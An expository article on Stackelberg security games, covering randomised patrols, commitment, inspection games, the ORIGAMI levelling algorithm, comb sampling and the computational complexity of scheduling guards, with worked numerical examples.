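# Security games: from guarding airports and planning patrols to defending computer networks

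## Background: why defenders randomise and why committing first can help

Security games are mathematical models of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards, inspectors or sensors to protect everything that matters, and an attacker, who studies the defence before choosing where to strike. They belong to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's choices. The models came into daily use in 2007, when police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to randomise their road checkpoints and dog patrols. An and Tambe list later applications in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG)*, including air marshals, coast guard patrols and protecting wildlife from poachers.

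A museum with two galleries and one night guard illustrates the difficulty. The painting in the east gallery is worth 2 to both the museum and a thief, and the painting in the west gallery is worth 1 to both. The thief will enter one gallery on one night. If the guard is there, the thief leaves with nothing; otherwise, he leaves with the painting.

Suppose the guard follows a rota, and the thief has watched the building long enough to work it out. He can take the east painting on any night the rota sends her west, and if it never does, he can take the west painting. The museum therefore loses at least 1 whatever the rota is, and making it more complicated only means the thief needs longer to learn it.

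Randomising helps if the odds are well chosen. If the guard tosses a fair coin each evening, the thief goes east, finds the gallery empty half the time and expects to take 2 × ½ = 1, the same as he would get if she stayed in the east all year. Suppose instead that she is in the east with probability x. The thief expects 2(1 − x) from the east gallery and x from the west, and he chooses whichever is larger. The larger value is lowest when the two are equal, at x = 2/3. He then expects 2/3 from either gallery and can do no better even if he knows the odds.

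Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2009), in *Optimizing Randomized Patrols*, make the same point about real patrols: a predictable patroller is ineffective, but dividing patrol time equally among the targets may make little sense. They observe that law enforcement had long recognised the importance of random patrols without settling what kind of randomness to use. Much of the older research on police patrols took the frequency of crime at each place as given, which is often reasonable in the short run for ordinary crime. This assumption suits art thieves and terrorists poorly, because they move to wherever patrols are thin.

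### Strategies, value and equilibrium

In the museum, the galleries are the targets and the guard is a resource, one unit of protection. A pure strategy is one definite plan, such as "stand in the east gallery tonight". A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such plans, such as "east with probability 2/3, west with probability 1/3". A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. When outcomes depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. A best response is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff given the other player's strategy. The thief's only best response to the coin-tossing guard is to go east, but if the guard is in the east two thirds of the time, both galleries are best responses.

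Because the thief gains exactly what the museum loses, this is a zero-sum game. The thief can randomise too. If he goes east with probability 1/3 and west with probability 2/3, the museum expects to lose 1 × 2/3 when the guard is in the east and 2 × 1/3 when she is in the west, so he collects 2/3 on average wherever she stands. (He mostly goes after the cheaper painting, since the guard is mostly with the dearer one.) She can hold the loss down to 2/3, and he can push it up to 2/3. That the two figures meet is no accident of the example. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they meet in every finite two-player zero-sum game, a result that mathematicians call the minimax theorem:

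$$\max_{\sigma_1}\min_{s_2} u_1(\sigma_1,s_2)=\min_{\sigma_2}\max_{s_1} u_1(s_1,\sigma_2)$$

Here u₁ is the first player's payoff, σ is a mixed strategy and s is a pure one. The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee herself, and the right side is the lowest payoff the second player can hold her to. Both sides equal the value of the game, which is −2/3 in the museum example. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains why we can expect this value in practice when sophisticated players meet repeatedly. A player who was averaging less could switch to a strategy that guarantees it.

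The guard's 2/3 and the thief's 1/3 also form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In two-player zero-sum games, the Nash equilibria are exactly the pairs of strategies that achieve these guarantees. In other games, players may not be able to work out from the theory alone which equilibrium to prepare for. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or if both keep right, and both outcomes are equilibria.

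Real security problems tend not to be zero-sum, because an attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack or its propaganda value, which may matter little to the defender. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that the games behind the deployed systems were not zero-sum, and the order of play starts to matter in such games.

### Moving first

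A player who commits, called the leader, fixes a strategy in advance, which the other player, the follower, can observe before responding. In a zero-sum game, committing to the right mixed strategy makes no difference. The museum could publish the guard's odds and still lose only 2/3. Conitzer illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors, where announcing "rock" is foolish but announcing "each with probability one third" does no harm.

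Outside that class, a leader can do strictly better than she would if both players chose at the same time. Korzhyk and colleagues show this with a small game. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays c | Column plays d |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Row plays b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

When both players move simultaneously, the row player plays a, because it gives her more than b in both columns (1 rather than 0 in c, and 3 rather than 2 in d). The column player can work this out, so he plays c, which gives him 1 against a, while d would give him 0. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (a, c), and the row player gets 1.

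If she instead commits to b before he moves, he gets 0 from c and 1 from d, so he plays d and she gets 2. Row b is worse for her in every column, but committing to it doubles her payoff because it changes what he does.

The row player can do better still by committing to a mixture. If she plays a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p, the column player expects p from c and 1 − p from d, so he is willing to play d as long as p is at most ½. Her payoff is then 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, which rises with p. If p is above ½, he switches to c and her payoff drops to p, which is at most 1. Her best commitment is therefore p = ½, which yields 2.5.

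These gains depend on two conditions. First, the commitment has to bind. If the row player only says that she will play b, she will want to switch to a once he has settled on d, since that would give her 3. He can see this, so he ignores her announcement and plays c. Second, he has to learn the odds without learning the outcome of the draw. If she tosses her coin in front of him, he sees a after heads and answers c, which gives her 1, and he sees b after tails and answers d, which gives her 2. Her average is 1.5, less than she would get by committing to b outright. Similarly, if the museum's thief learns each evening's draw, he takes the west painting on two nights in three and the east painting on the third, for an average of 4/3. The guard would have done better to stay in the east gallery every night.

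A security force can commit to a probability by using the same mixed strategy long enough for attackers to observe it. In the airport setting described by An and Tambe, the defender does this for months at a time while the attacker carries out surveillance, so the attacker can learn the frequencies but not each day's assignment. Researchers disagree about how much real attackers watch, and Korzhyk and colleagues doubt that they always do, for instance when the officers are undercover. Where surveillance does take place, the theory needs weaker assumptions. The defender still has to estimate the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker needs to know only the defender's strategy. In simultaneous play, the attacker would have to deduce that strategy from the defender's payoffs, which Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice.

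At p = ½, the column player is indifferent between c and d, and the row player gets 2.5 only if he picks d. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment when the follower plays a best response and breaks ties in the leader's favour. (Games of this kind are named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg.) The usual defence of the tie-breaking assumption is that the leader can remove the tie by giving up very little. If she plays a with probability 0.49, d is strictly better for him, and she gets 2.49.

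That defence works only if the follower notices small differences in his payoffs. At 0.49 he expects 0.51 from d and 0.49 from c, so a slip that lowers his payoff by 0.02 lowers the leader's from 2.49 to 0.49. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that the example is typical. If the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one her optimal commitment is unique, and it is either a pure strategy or a mixture at which the follower has another best response that leaves her worse off. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because whenever the follower is indifferent between two replies, the leader is too. For other games, the theorem is a fair reason not to rely on the exact probabilities in an optimal mixture, particularly against human opponents.

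### How much commitment is worth, and how to compute it

Committing to a pure strategy can hurt the leader, as with "rock", but being able to commit to a mixed strategy does not hurt her in two-player games. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved this in general in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, showing that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as her Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

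If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, committing first gives her at least the payoff of her best Nash equilibrium. She can commit to her strategy from that equilibrium, and every action the follower might have played in it is still a best response. Another commitment may give her more. If the follower could break ties either way, her payoff may fall anywhere within an interval, and von Stengel and Zamir showed that this interval still compares favourably with the corresponding interval for Nash equilibrium.

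In a correlated equilibrium, a device draws a pair of moves from a distribution known to both players and privately tells each player only their own move. Neither player can gain by disobeying. A traffic light does roughly this for two drivers at a crossing. Every Nash equilibrium is a special case in which the two draws are independent, so the best correlated equilibrium can give a player a higher payoff than any Nash equilibrium. The stronger half of the theorem is that the leader does at least as well as in the best correlated equilibrium. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

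A police scheduler who commits first still has to find a good commitment. The leader has infinitely many mixtures to choose from, and testing a grid of them quickly becomes impractical. With ten pure strategies and probabilities in steps of one per cent, the grid contains more than four trillion mixtures. In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a much better method that uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. Computers can solve even large linear programming problems quickly.

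The idea is to guess the follower's reply, find the best commitment that makes the guess correct, and repeat for every possible reply. For a guessed reply t, the unknowns are the probabilities p(s₁) that the leader puts on each of her pure strategies s₁, and the programme, as Conitzer sets it out, is

$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_{s_1} p(s_1)\,u_1(s_1,t)$$

$$\text{subject to}\ \sum_{s_1} p(s_1)\,\bigl(u_2(s_1,t)-u_2(s_1,s_2)\bigr)\ \ge\ 0\ \ \text{for every reply } s_2$$

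with the probabilities non-negative and adding up to 1. The first line is the leader's expected payoff if the follower does play t. The second requires that no other reply pay him more than t does. Some guesses may be impossible to satisfy, because no mixture makes that reply a best response, and the method discards them. The best of the remaining solutions is the optimal commitment.

The small game above needs two programmes. For the guess c, the leader maximises p subject to p ≥ 1 − p, which gives p = 1 and a payoff of 1. For the guess d, she maximises 2 + p subject to 1 − p ≥ p, which gives p = ½ and a payoff of 2.5. She keeps the second solution because its payoff is higher.

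The time needed to solve the leader's problem grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Finding even one Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which computer scientists generally do not expect a fast algorithm. The leader's problem is therefore the easier of the two, although it looks more elaborate. In security work, however, the table soon becomes too large to write out, because the number of ways to assign guards to places grows exponentially.

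Conitzer and Dmytro Korzhyk later merged the separate programmes into a single one, which gives another way to see von Stengel and Zamir's result. The merged programme has the same constraints that define a correlated equilibrium, except those ensuring that the leader has no incentive to disobey. Removing constraints can never lower a maximum, so the leader gets at least as much from commitment as from her best correlated equilibrium.

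### Where the models came from

The leader and the follower were originally business firms. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's nineteenth-century model, two producers choose their quantities at the same time; von Stackelberg let one of them choose first. Suppose the market price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm can commit first, it makes 6 units and its rival cuts back to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. The leader here commits to a definite quantity rather than randomising.

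Randomised defence has separate military origins. Alpern and colleagues trace games of attack and defence in military operations research to Philip Morse and George Kimball's work of 1950. Closely related problems include interdiction, in which a commander with limited forces tries to cut an enemy's supply routes; infiltration games, in which a guard tries to keep an intruder out of a sensitive site; and search games, in which a searcher tries to find a hidden person as quickly as possible. Alpern and colleagues drew particularly on search games for their theory of patrols.

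The two lines met in arms control. *On the Inspection Game* (Ferguson and Melolidakis) credits Melvin Dresher with the first inspection game, designed in the 1960s to study how to check for treaty violations. An inspector has fewer inspections than there are days, and the other side can count her visits. The smallest case has two days, one inspection and one intended violation. The violator gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if she catches it, and the inspector's payoffs are the reverse. If he waits and she inspects on the first day, he violates freely on the second and she loses 1. If he waits and she saves her inspection, he has to behave on the second day and nobody loses anything. Let p be the probability that she inspects on the first day. On average, she then loses p if he waits and (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p if he violates on the first day. The two losses are equal at p = 1/3,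 and the value of the game to her is −1/3. The general formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives the same answer.

Maschler (1966) introduced commitment to inspection games in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, which supposes that the inspector can announce her mixed strategy in advance. The inspected side cannot do the same, because it has promised to comply and can hardly announce that it will cheat. Maschler also dropped the zero-sum assumption, since even a detected violation is bad for the inspector because it means the inspection regime has failed. Suppose she loses ½ when she detects one. If both sides choose simultaneously, von Stengel's formulas show that she still inspects on the first day with probability 1/3, the inspected side cheats that day with probability 2/3, and her expected loss is 2/3.

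If she can commit, she announces the same probability of 1/3. The violator is indifferent between striking and waiting, but a slightly higher probability would make him strictly prefer to wait, so in equilibrium he waits. She now loses only when her single inspection falls on the first day, so her expected loss is 1/3. Commitment halves her loss without changing how often she inspects on either day. Von Stengel describes how a "roulette wheel" or other randomising device could make such an announcement believable, provided the other side can verify its odds.

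*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats this kind of leadership as a natural part of inspection theory, which by then had spread from arms control to areas such as tax audits and fare evasion. Researchers soon moved from modelling inspectors to modelling guards. In 2009 Christopher Kiekintveld and colleagues defined the class of games now called "security games", in which both players' payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a resource is covering it.

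## The standard security game, with a worked example

The standard security game extends the museum example to any number of targets and guards, and lets the two sides value each outcome differently.

The defender has m resources to protect n targets, with m smaller than n. The defender assigns each resource to a target, and the attacker chooses one target to attack. In the basic version, any resource can protect any target. Scheduling air marshals requires a more complicated version because they must fly home again. An and Tambe explain that modeling a single attack is reasonable for airports and ports because attacks there are rare and carefully planned, and one attack ends the game.

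Each target t has four payoffs. If the attacker strikes t, the defender receives $U_d^c(t)$ when a resource covers t and $U_d^u(t)$ when none does. The attacker receives $U_a^c(t)$ and $U_a^u(t)$ in the same two cases. A security game makes two assumptions about these payoffs.

The first is that nothing else affects the payoffs. If the attacker strikes terminal 4, it makes no difference whether terminal 2 had a guard, or whether terminal 4 had two guards rather than one. The defender's mixed strategy, which may spread over a huge number of assignments, therefore matters only through the coverage probabilities $c_t$, the chance that each target has a guard when the attack comes. If the attacker chooses t, the two sides expect

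$$U_d(t,c)=c_t\,U_d^c(t)+(1-c_t)\,U_d^u(t)$$

$$U_a(t,c)=c_t\,U_a^c(t)+(1-c_t)\,U_a^u(t)$$

The second assumption is that cover always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so $U_d^c(t)>U_d^u(t)$ and $U_a^c(t)<U_a^u(t)$ for every target. This is weaker than assuming a zero-sum game. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that both sides can gain if the attacker switches from a sensitive, heavily guarded target to an unguarded one that the defender hardly cares about.

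A strong Stackelberg equilibrium of this game consists of a coverage vector c\* and a target t\* that meet three conditions:

1. The attacker can do no better elsewhere: $U_a(t^*,c^*)\ge U_a(t,c^*)$ for every target t.
2. If several targets tie for the attacker, t\* is the one among them that is best for the defender.
3. No other coverage vector would give the defender more, once the attacker has responded to it in the same way.

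### Four targets and two guards

Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give the following example, in which the defender has two guards.

| Payoff | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, uncovered | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Attacker, covered | −1 | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| Defender, uncovered | −1 | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| Defender, covered | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

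Target 4 is the most valuable to both sides, and an attack there costs the defender 2 even if a guard is present. Putting the attacker's numbers into the formula gives his expected payoff from each target:

- target 1: 1 − 2c₁
- target 2: 2 − 6c₂
- target 3: 4 − 8c₃
- target 4: 10 − 15c₄

With no guards, the attacker chooses target 4 and gets 10. Covering any other target at this stage wouldn't change his choice, so the defender covers only target 4 until it is worth no more to the attacker than his second choice, target 3. That happens when 10 − 15c₄ = 4, so c₄ = 0.4.

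From here she has to cover both targets 3 and 4, because covering target 4 alone would send him to target 3. She raises coverage on the two together, keeping them equally attractive to him, until each is worth 2, the same as target 2. She then raises coverage on all three until each is worth 1, the same as target 1, and finally raises coverage on all four. The table shows the coverage at the end of each stage, with the total in the last column, in units of one full-time guard.

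| Attacker's best payoff | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | Guards used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 1.14 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

In the last stage, the defender lowers all four payoffs by 1. This takes 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/15 of a guard (about 0.86), which is exactly what she has left. The final coverage is 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and the attacker's expected payoff is 0 whichever target he attacks.

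Target 1 is the least valuable of the four targets, but it gets as much cover as target 3 because the attacker loses little by being caught there. A full-time guard lowers his payoff by 15 at target 4 but by only 2 at target 1, so making target 1 even slightly less attractive takes a lot of cover. Allocating guards in proportion to value would give target 1 less cover than target 3.

The defender's expected payoffs at this coverage are −0.5 at target 1, −1.67 at target 2, −1.5 at target 3 and −4.67 at target 4. All four targets are equally good for the attacker, so in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium he attacks target 1, the best of them for her, and she gets −0.5. She can make him strictly prefer target 1 by cutting its coverage to 0.49, which lowers her payoff by 0.01. But if he missed so small a difference and attacked target 4, she would get −4.67.

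If she had instead divided her guards equally, covering each target half the time, the attacker's expected payoffs from the four targets would be 0, −1, 0 and 2.5. He would attack target 4, leaving her with −6. Even a completely predictable defence would do better. If she posted the guards permanently at targets 3 and 4, he would attack target 2 and she would get −2. Randomising helps here only if she sets the probabilities according to how much the attacker values each target. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), which uses a security game to test general optimisation software, reports a similar gap in its own example, where optimised coverage reduced the defender's expected loss by about 80% compared with equal coverage.

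### Why levelling works, and why it is fast

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues introduced the levelling procedure in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games* (2009). It is called ORIGAMI, short for "Optimizing Resources in Games using Maximal Indifference". They call the targets that tie for the attacker's best payoff the attack set, and ORIGAMI makes this set as large as the defender's resources allow.

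Their proof that the result is optimal rests on the two assumptions above. Coverage outside the attack set doesn't help the defender, since the attacker would not have gone there. Adding a target to the set, with coverage elsewhere unchanged, can't hurt her, because he breaks ties in her favour. Once she has used all her guards, she can add coverage to one target in the set only by taking it from another, which he will then attack. In the example, moving 0.1 of a guard from target 4 to target 1 raises his payoff at target 4 to 1.5. He attacks there, and her payoff falls from −0.5 to −5.47.

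The levelling does not use the defender's payoffs. Given the second assumption, her best coverage is the one that makes the attacker's best option as bad as possible, and her own payoffs determine only which of the tied targets she would like him to choose. The method of Conitzer and Sandholm takes more steps, solving one linear programme for each reply by the attacker. All four programmes return the coverage vector found above, with payoffs to the defender of −0.5, −1.67, −1.5 and −4.67, and she keeps the solution for target 1 because it gives her the highest payoff.

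ORIGAMI can also stop before the guards run out. With three guards, the defender could use 2.86 of them to push the attacker's payoff down to −1, at which point target 1 would have a guard all the time. The remaining 0.14 can't lower his payoff any further, because he can always get −1 by attacking target 1 and being caught. A real attacker might well stay at home instead, but in the basic model he has to attack something. An analyst who thinks the attacker can be deterred may add "no attack" as an option worth 0 to him. The defender then prevents any attack by pushing his payoff below 0 at every target.

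ORIGAMI is fast because it computes the probability that each target is covered, without enumerating the possible assignments of guards. Kiekintveld and colleagues count about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to place 10 guards on 100 targets, while the coverage vector for the same problem has 100 entries. The algorithm sorts the targets by their value to the attacker when uncovered and works down the list, and each step needs only a few divisions.

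Kiekintveld and colleagues compared ORIGAMI with ERASER, their more general method. ERASER also works with coverage probabilities, but it uses mixed-integer programming, which is like linear programming but slower because some unknowns must be whole numbers. On random games with 3,000 targets and 25 resources, ERASER took 13.3 minutes and ORIGAMI took seconds. In a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 resources, ORIGAMI finished in 1.51 hours on the hardware of the time.

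*Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources* (Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld, 2011) gives an even faster algorithm for a restricted case in which a covered target is worth nothing to the attacker. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of targets. Computing the coverage is therefore no longer a practical obstacle for the basic game.

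### From coverage to a daily assignment

A guard can't be at target 1 half the time and at target 2 a third of the time in any literal sense on a given day. The defender needs a probability for each pair of targets that she might guard. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of guarding targets i and j, the pairs that include each target have to add up to its coverage:

$$p_{12}+p_{13}+p_{14}=\tfrac12,\qquad p_{12}+p_{23}+p_{24}=\tfrac13$$

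$$p_{13}+p_{23}+p_{34}=\tfrac12,\qquad p_{14}+p_{24}+p_{34}=\tfrac23$$

There are six unknowns and four equations, so if there is one solution, there are usually many. Kiekintveld and colleagues proved that a solution always exists when the resources are identical and can go anywhere, provided that no coverage probability exceeds 1 and the probabilities add up to no more than the number of resources.

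A simple way to find one is comb sampling, which *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) explains using buckets. Each guard is a bucket of height 1, and each target is a block as tall as its coverage. The defender stacks the blocks in order, and when a block overflows one bucket, she puts the rest at the bottom of the next. In our example, the first bucket holds target 1 from height 0 to 1/2, target 2 from 1/2 to 5/6, and part of target 3 from 5/6 to 1. The second holds the rest of target 3 from 0 to 1/3 and target 4 from 1/3 to 1.

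Each morning she draws a random height between 0 and 1 and guards the two targets found at that height:

| Height drawn | Targets guarded | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 1 and 3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 1 and 4 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 to 5/6 | 2 and 4 | 1/3 |
| 5/6 to 1 | 3 and 4 | 1/6 |

Target 4, for example, appears in the last three rows, which add up to 2/3. No block is taller than a bucket, so the two parts of a split block never sit at the same height, and no target ever gets two guards at once. The technique builds on *Urban Security* (2010), in which Tsai, Yin and colleagues needed to turn solutions of a simplified game into actual placements on a road network.

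In the standard game, it doesn't matter which solution the defender picks, because the payoffs depend only on coverage. It matters a lot if the attacker can see whether a particular target has a guard before choosing where to attack. Suppose he can see target 1. Under the assignments above, when target 1 has a guard, the other guard is at target 3 two times in three and never at target 2. Target 4 is then unguarded two times in three, so the attacker chooses it. When target 1 has no guard, he attacks target 3. The defender's average payoff is −4.67.

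Another roster gives exactly the same coverage: the pair {1,4} with probability 1/3, and the pairs {1,3}, {2,3}, {2,4} and {3,4} with probability 1/6 each. Now the attacker learns nothing about target 4 from seeing a guard at target 1, because target 4 is still covered with probability 2/3. He now does best to attack target 2 when he sees a guard and target 1 when he doesn't, and the defender's average payoff is −1.5.

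Xu and colleagues found that under leaks of this kind, the best strategy may need entirely different coverage. They also found that finding this strategy is NP-hard in general, so computer scientists do not expect any method to solve every large case quickly. As an easy precaution, they suggest shuffling the order of the blocks before each draw. This keeps the coverage the same but spreads the probability over far more assignments, so one guard's position reveals less about the others.

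### Linked targets

The first assumption, that only the attacked target matters, is false for many systems. If an intruder who breaks into one server can use it to reach others, the value of attacking that server depends on the value of those others too.

Letchford and Vorobeychik (2012), in *Computing Optimal Security Strategies for Interdependent Assets*, showed that links between targets need not ruin the model. Let $w_{t'}$ be the loss from target t' failing by itself, and let $z_{o,t'}(t)$ be the probability that t' fails when the attacker strikes t, where o is the level of protection at t. The expected loss from an attack on t is

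$$\sum_{t'} z_{o,t'}(t)\,w_{t'}$$

The important restriction is that the chance of damage spreading may depend on the protection at t, the target where the attack began, but not on the protection anywhere else. This lets the analyst add the expected knock-on damage to the payoffs of t and treat the targets as independent again. Letchford and Vorobeychik defend the restriction with the example of airline baggage. Airlines screen the bags passengers check in with them but rarely screen bags thoroughly when they arrive from another carrier, so one airline's strict screening does little against a bomb that got past another's. They think many computer networks have the same weakness, with strong defences at the edge and few inside.

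Suppose that in the four-target game an attack on an unguarded target 1 spreads to target 4 half the time, and that a guard at target 4 can't stop an attack that arrives this way. Adding half of target 4's uncovered payoffs to target 1's makes an unguarded target 1 worth 6 to the attacker and −6 to the defender. If she keeps the old coverage, he expects 2.5 from attacking target 1 and she expects −3. Levelling again with the new numbers raises the coverage of target 1 from 0.50 to 0.76 and improves her expected payoff to −1.47. The penalty for ignoring the links can be far larger in bigger networks. Letchford and Vorobeychik proved that in some families of games it grows in proportion to the number of targets.

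If a guard at target 4 *can* stop the spread, the trick fails, because the payoff at target 1 depends on how often both targets are open at once, which coverage probabilities alone don't determine. The two rosters have the same coverage probabilities, but the comb roster never leaves targets 1 and 4 open together, so damage would never spread. The second roster, which did much better against a leak, leaves both open one day in six.

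Links also matter when the attacker can strike several places together. If two bridges lead into a town, destroying both may be far more than twice as bad as destroying one. Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022) explain in *Additive Security Games* that most research avoids this problem by assuming additivity, which means that the payoff from several attacks is the sum of the payoffs from each. Coverage probabilities then still provide all the information needed. Wang and Shroff (2017) dropped this assumption in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* and showed that each such game is equivalent to a combinatorial optimisation problem over the defender's possible assignments. Some of these problems are easy, but the general case is NP-hard.

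A single resource can also protect several targets at once, as when a camera watches three doors. Gan, An and Vorobeychik (2015) proved in *Security Games with Protection Externalities* that finding a strong Stackelberg equilibrium becomes NP-hard when a resource also protects nearby targets.

### Guards who sometimes fail

The basic model can handle the simplest kind of imperfect protection without any change, because the four payoffs are already averages. If a guard at target 4 stops only 80% of attacks, the attacker's payoff when the target is covered becomes 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 10 = −2, and the defender's becomes 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−10) = −3.6. Cover still helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so levelling still works.

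If guards were only 80% effective at all four targets, the attacker's payoff would level off at 0.47 rather than 0, and the defender's loss would rise from 0.5 to 0.73. She would also have to move guards towards the more dangerous targets, raising coverage of target 4 from 0.67 to 0.79 and reducing coverage of target 1 from 0.50 to 0.33.

The basic model cannot represent degrees of protection. Two dogs may find a bomb that one would miss, but in the model a second resource at a covered target adds nothing. A firewall has many settings, and the strict ones slow everybody's work down. Letchford and Vorobeychik therefore replaced the choice between "covered" and "uncovered" with a list of security configurations for each target, each with its own payoffs and cost. The defender chooses a probability for every configuration, and the costs can replace the fixed number of guards. Solving the problem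 still takes only one linear programme per target if the targets are independent or satisfy Letchford and Vorobeychik's restriction on how damage spreads.

### Payoffs that experts must estimate

The calculation assumes that the sixteen numbers in the example are known. In practice, experts have to supply them, and the attacker's half of the table is harder to fill in because it describes the wishes of a person they have probably never met. That half also determines the coverage, so an agency can be quite wrong about its own losses and still set the coverage correctly.

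The levelled solution is sensitive to small errors in the payoff estimates because it leaves the attacker indifferent between all the targets. Suppose his payoff for attacking target 4 when it is unguarded is 10.1 rather than 10. His expected payoff is then 0.03 there and 0 elsewhere, so he attacks target 4. This 1% error in one estimate lowers the defender's expected payoff from −0.5 to −4.67.

In *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich call robustness to model errors a major challenge for security games. One established approach assigns a probability to each possible attacker, but they found that its algorithms don't scale well enough for many applications. They proposed asking for a range for each payoff instead of a single figure.

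In the four-target game, even a crude use of ranges helps a great deal. Suppose the defender plans as though the attacker valued unguarded targets 2, 3 and 4 a fifth more highly than her experts believe. Levelling with those figures gives coverage of 0.42, 0.35, 0.53 and 0.70. If the experts were right, the attacker now strictly prefers target 1, and the defender gets −0.58 instead of the −0.5 she would get by using their figures. He still prefers target 1, and she gets the same −0.58, if the experts' figures were too low by less than a fifth on any or all of the other three targets. This protection depends on the experts being right about how much he wants target 1.

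## Schedules, attacker types and the cost of computation

In the standard game, comb sampling turns coverage probabilities into a daily roster. This works because each guard covers one target and can be assigned to any of them. An air marshal, however, flies out on one plane and home on another, so she covers flights in pairs. A set of targets that one resource can cover in a single assignment is called a schedule. When schedules contain more than one target, the defender may be unable to carry out coverage probabilities that seem achievable given the number of resources.

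Sinha and colleagues show this by restricting the guards in the four-target game. The first guard can cover targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together, and the second can cover 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. Suppose the defender uses each of these four schedules half the time. Target 1 then gets half a guard from each resource, which adds up to 1, and the same sum works for the other three targets. Simple counting suggests that she can protect everything all the time, but she has only four possible joint assignments:

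| First guard | Second guard | Targets covered | Target missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | {1,4} | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| {1,2} | {2,3} | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| {3,4} | {1,4} | 1, 3, 4 | 2 |
| {3,4} | {2,3} | 2, 3, 4 | 1 |

The two guards always overlap at one target, and counting that target twice gives a total of 4. The defender covers exactly three targets every day, so the four coverage probabilities add up to 3.

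The defender's payoff also depends on how she combines the schedules. Suppose she tosses one coin, using the second row after heads and the third after tails. Each schedule comes up half the time, as planned, but target 4 is open on half the days. With the payoffs used earlier, the attacker expects 2.5 there and the defender expects −6. If each guard tosses a separate coin, every target is open on a quarter of the days, the attacker prefers target 1, and the defender expects −0.25. Her best plan never uses the fourth row. If she uses the first three with probabilities 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, target 1 always has a guard and is still the attacker's best option, with an expected payoff of −1, so she gets 0, the highest payoff in her table.

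### Which cases are hard

Kiekintveld and colleagues left open how hard it is to find the best commitment when resources have schedules. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) settled the main cases in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*. The difficulty depends on how many targets a schedule contains and on whether every resource can take every schedule.

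| | One target | Two targets, one from each of two groups | Any two targets | Three or more targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identical resources** | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| **Different resources** | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The second column applies to air marshals on simple round trips, since each trip pairs an outbound flight with a return flight. The problem is tractable if the marshals are interchangeable but NP-hard if they differ, for instance because they start from different cities.

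Single-target schedules are easy to compute with, even when the guards differ. The plan can be written as a table with a row for each guard and a column for each target, where each entry is the probability of sending that guard to that target. If no row or column adds up to more than 1, then by a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann the table is a weighted average of tables of zeros and ones that obey the same limits. Each of those tables is a legal assignment for one day, and its weight is the probability of using it. The comb roster in the previous section is one such average. It never sends the first guard to target 4 or the second to targets 1 and 2, so it would still work if those postings were forbidden.

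Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr use an old puzzle to prove that the game is hard to solve when schedules contain three targets. The puzzle is to decide whether some triples can be chosen from a collection so that every item appears exactly once. They make each item a target and each triple a schedule, and give the defender a third as many resources as there are targets. She can protect every target with certainty only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for solving the game would also solve the puzzle quickly.

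The proof for pairs with different resources starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, represents each variable by a ring of targets, where each schedule covers two neighbouring targets. There are two ways to cover the ring with the fewest schedules, both of which take every other schedule, and they stand for "true" and "false". Each uses up a different kind of resource and leaves the other kind free to cover targets that represent the formula's clauses.

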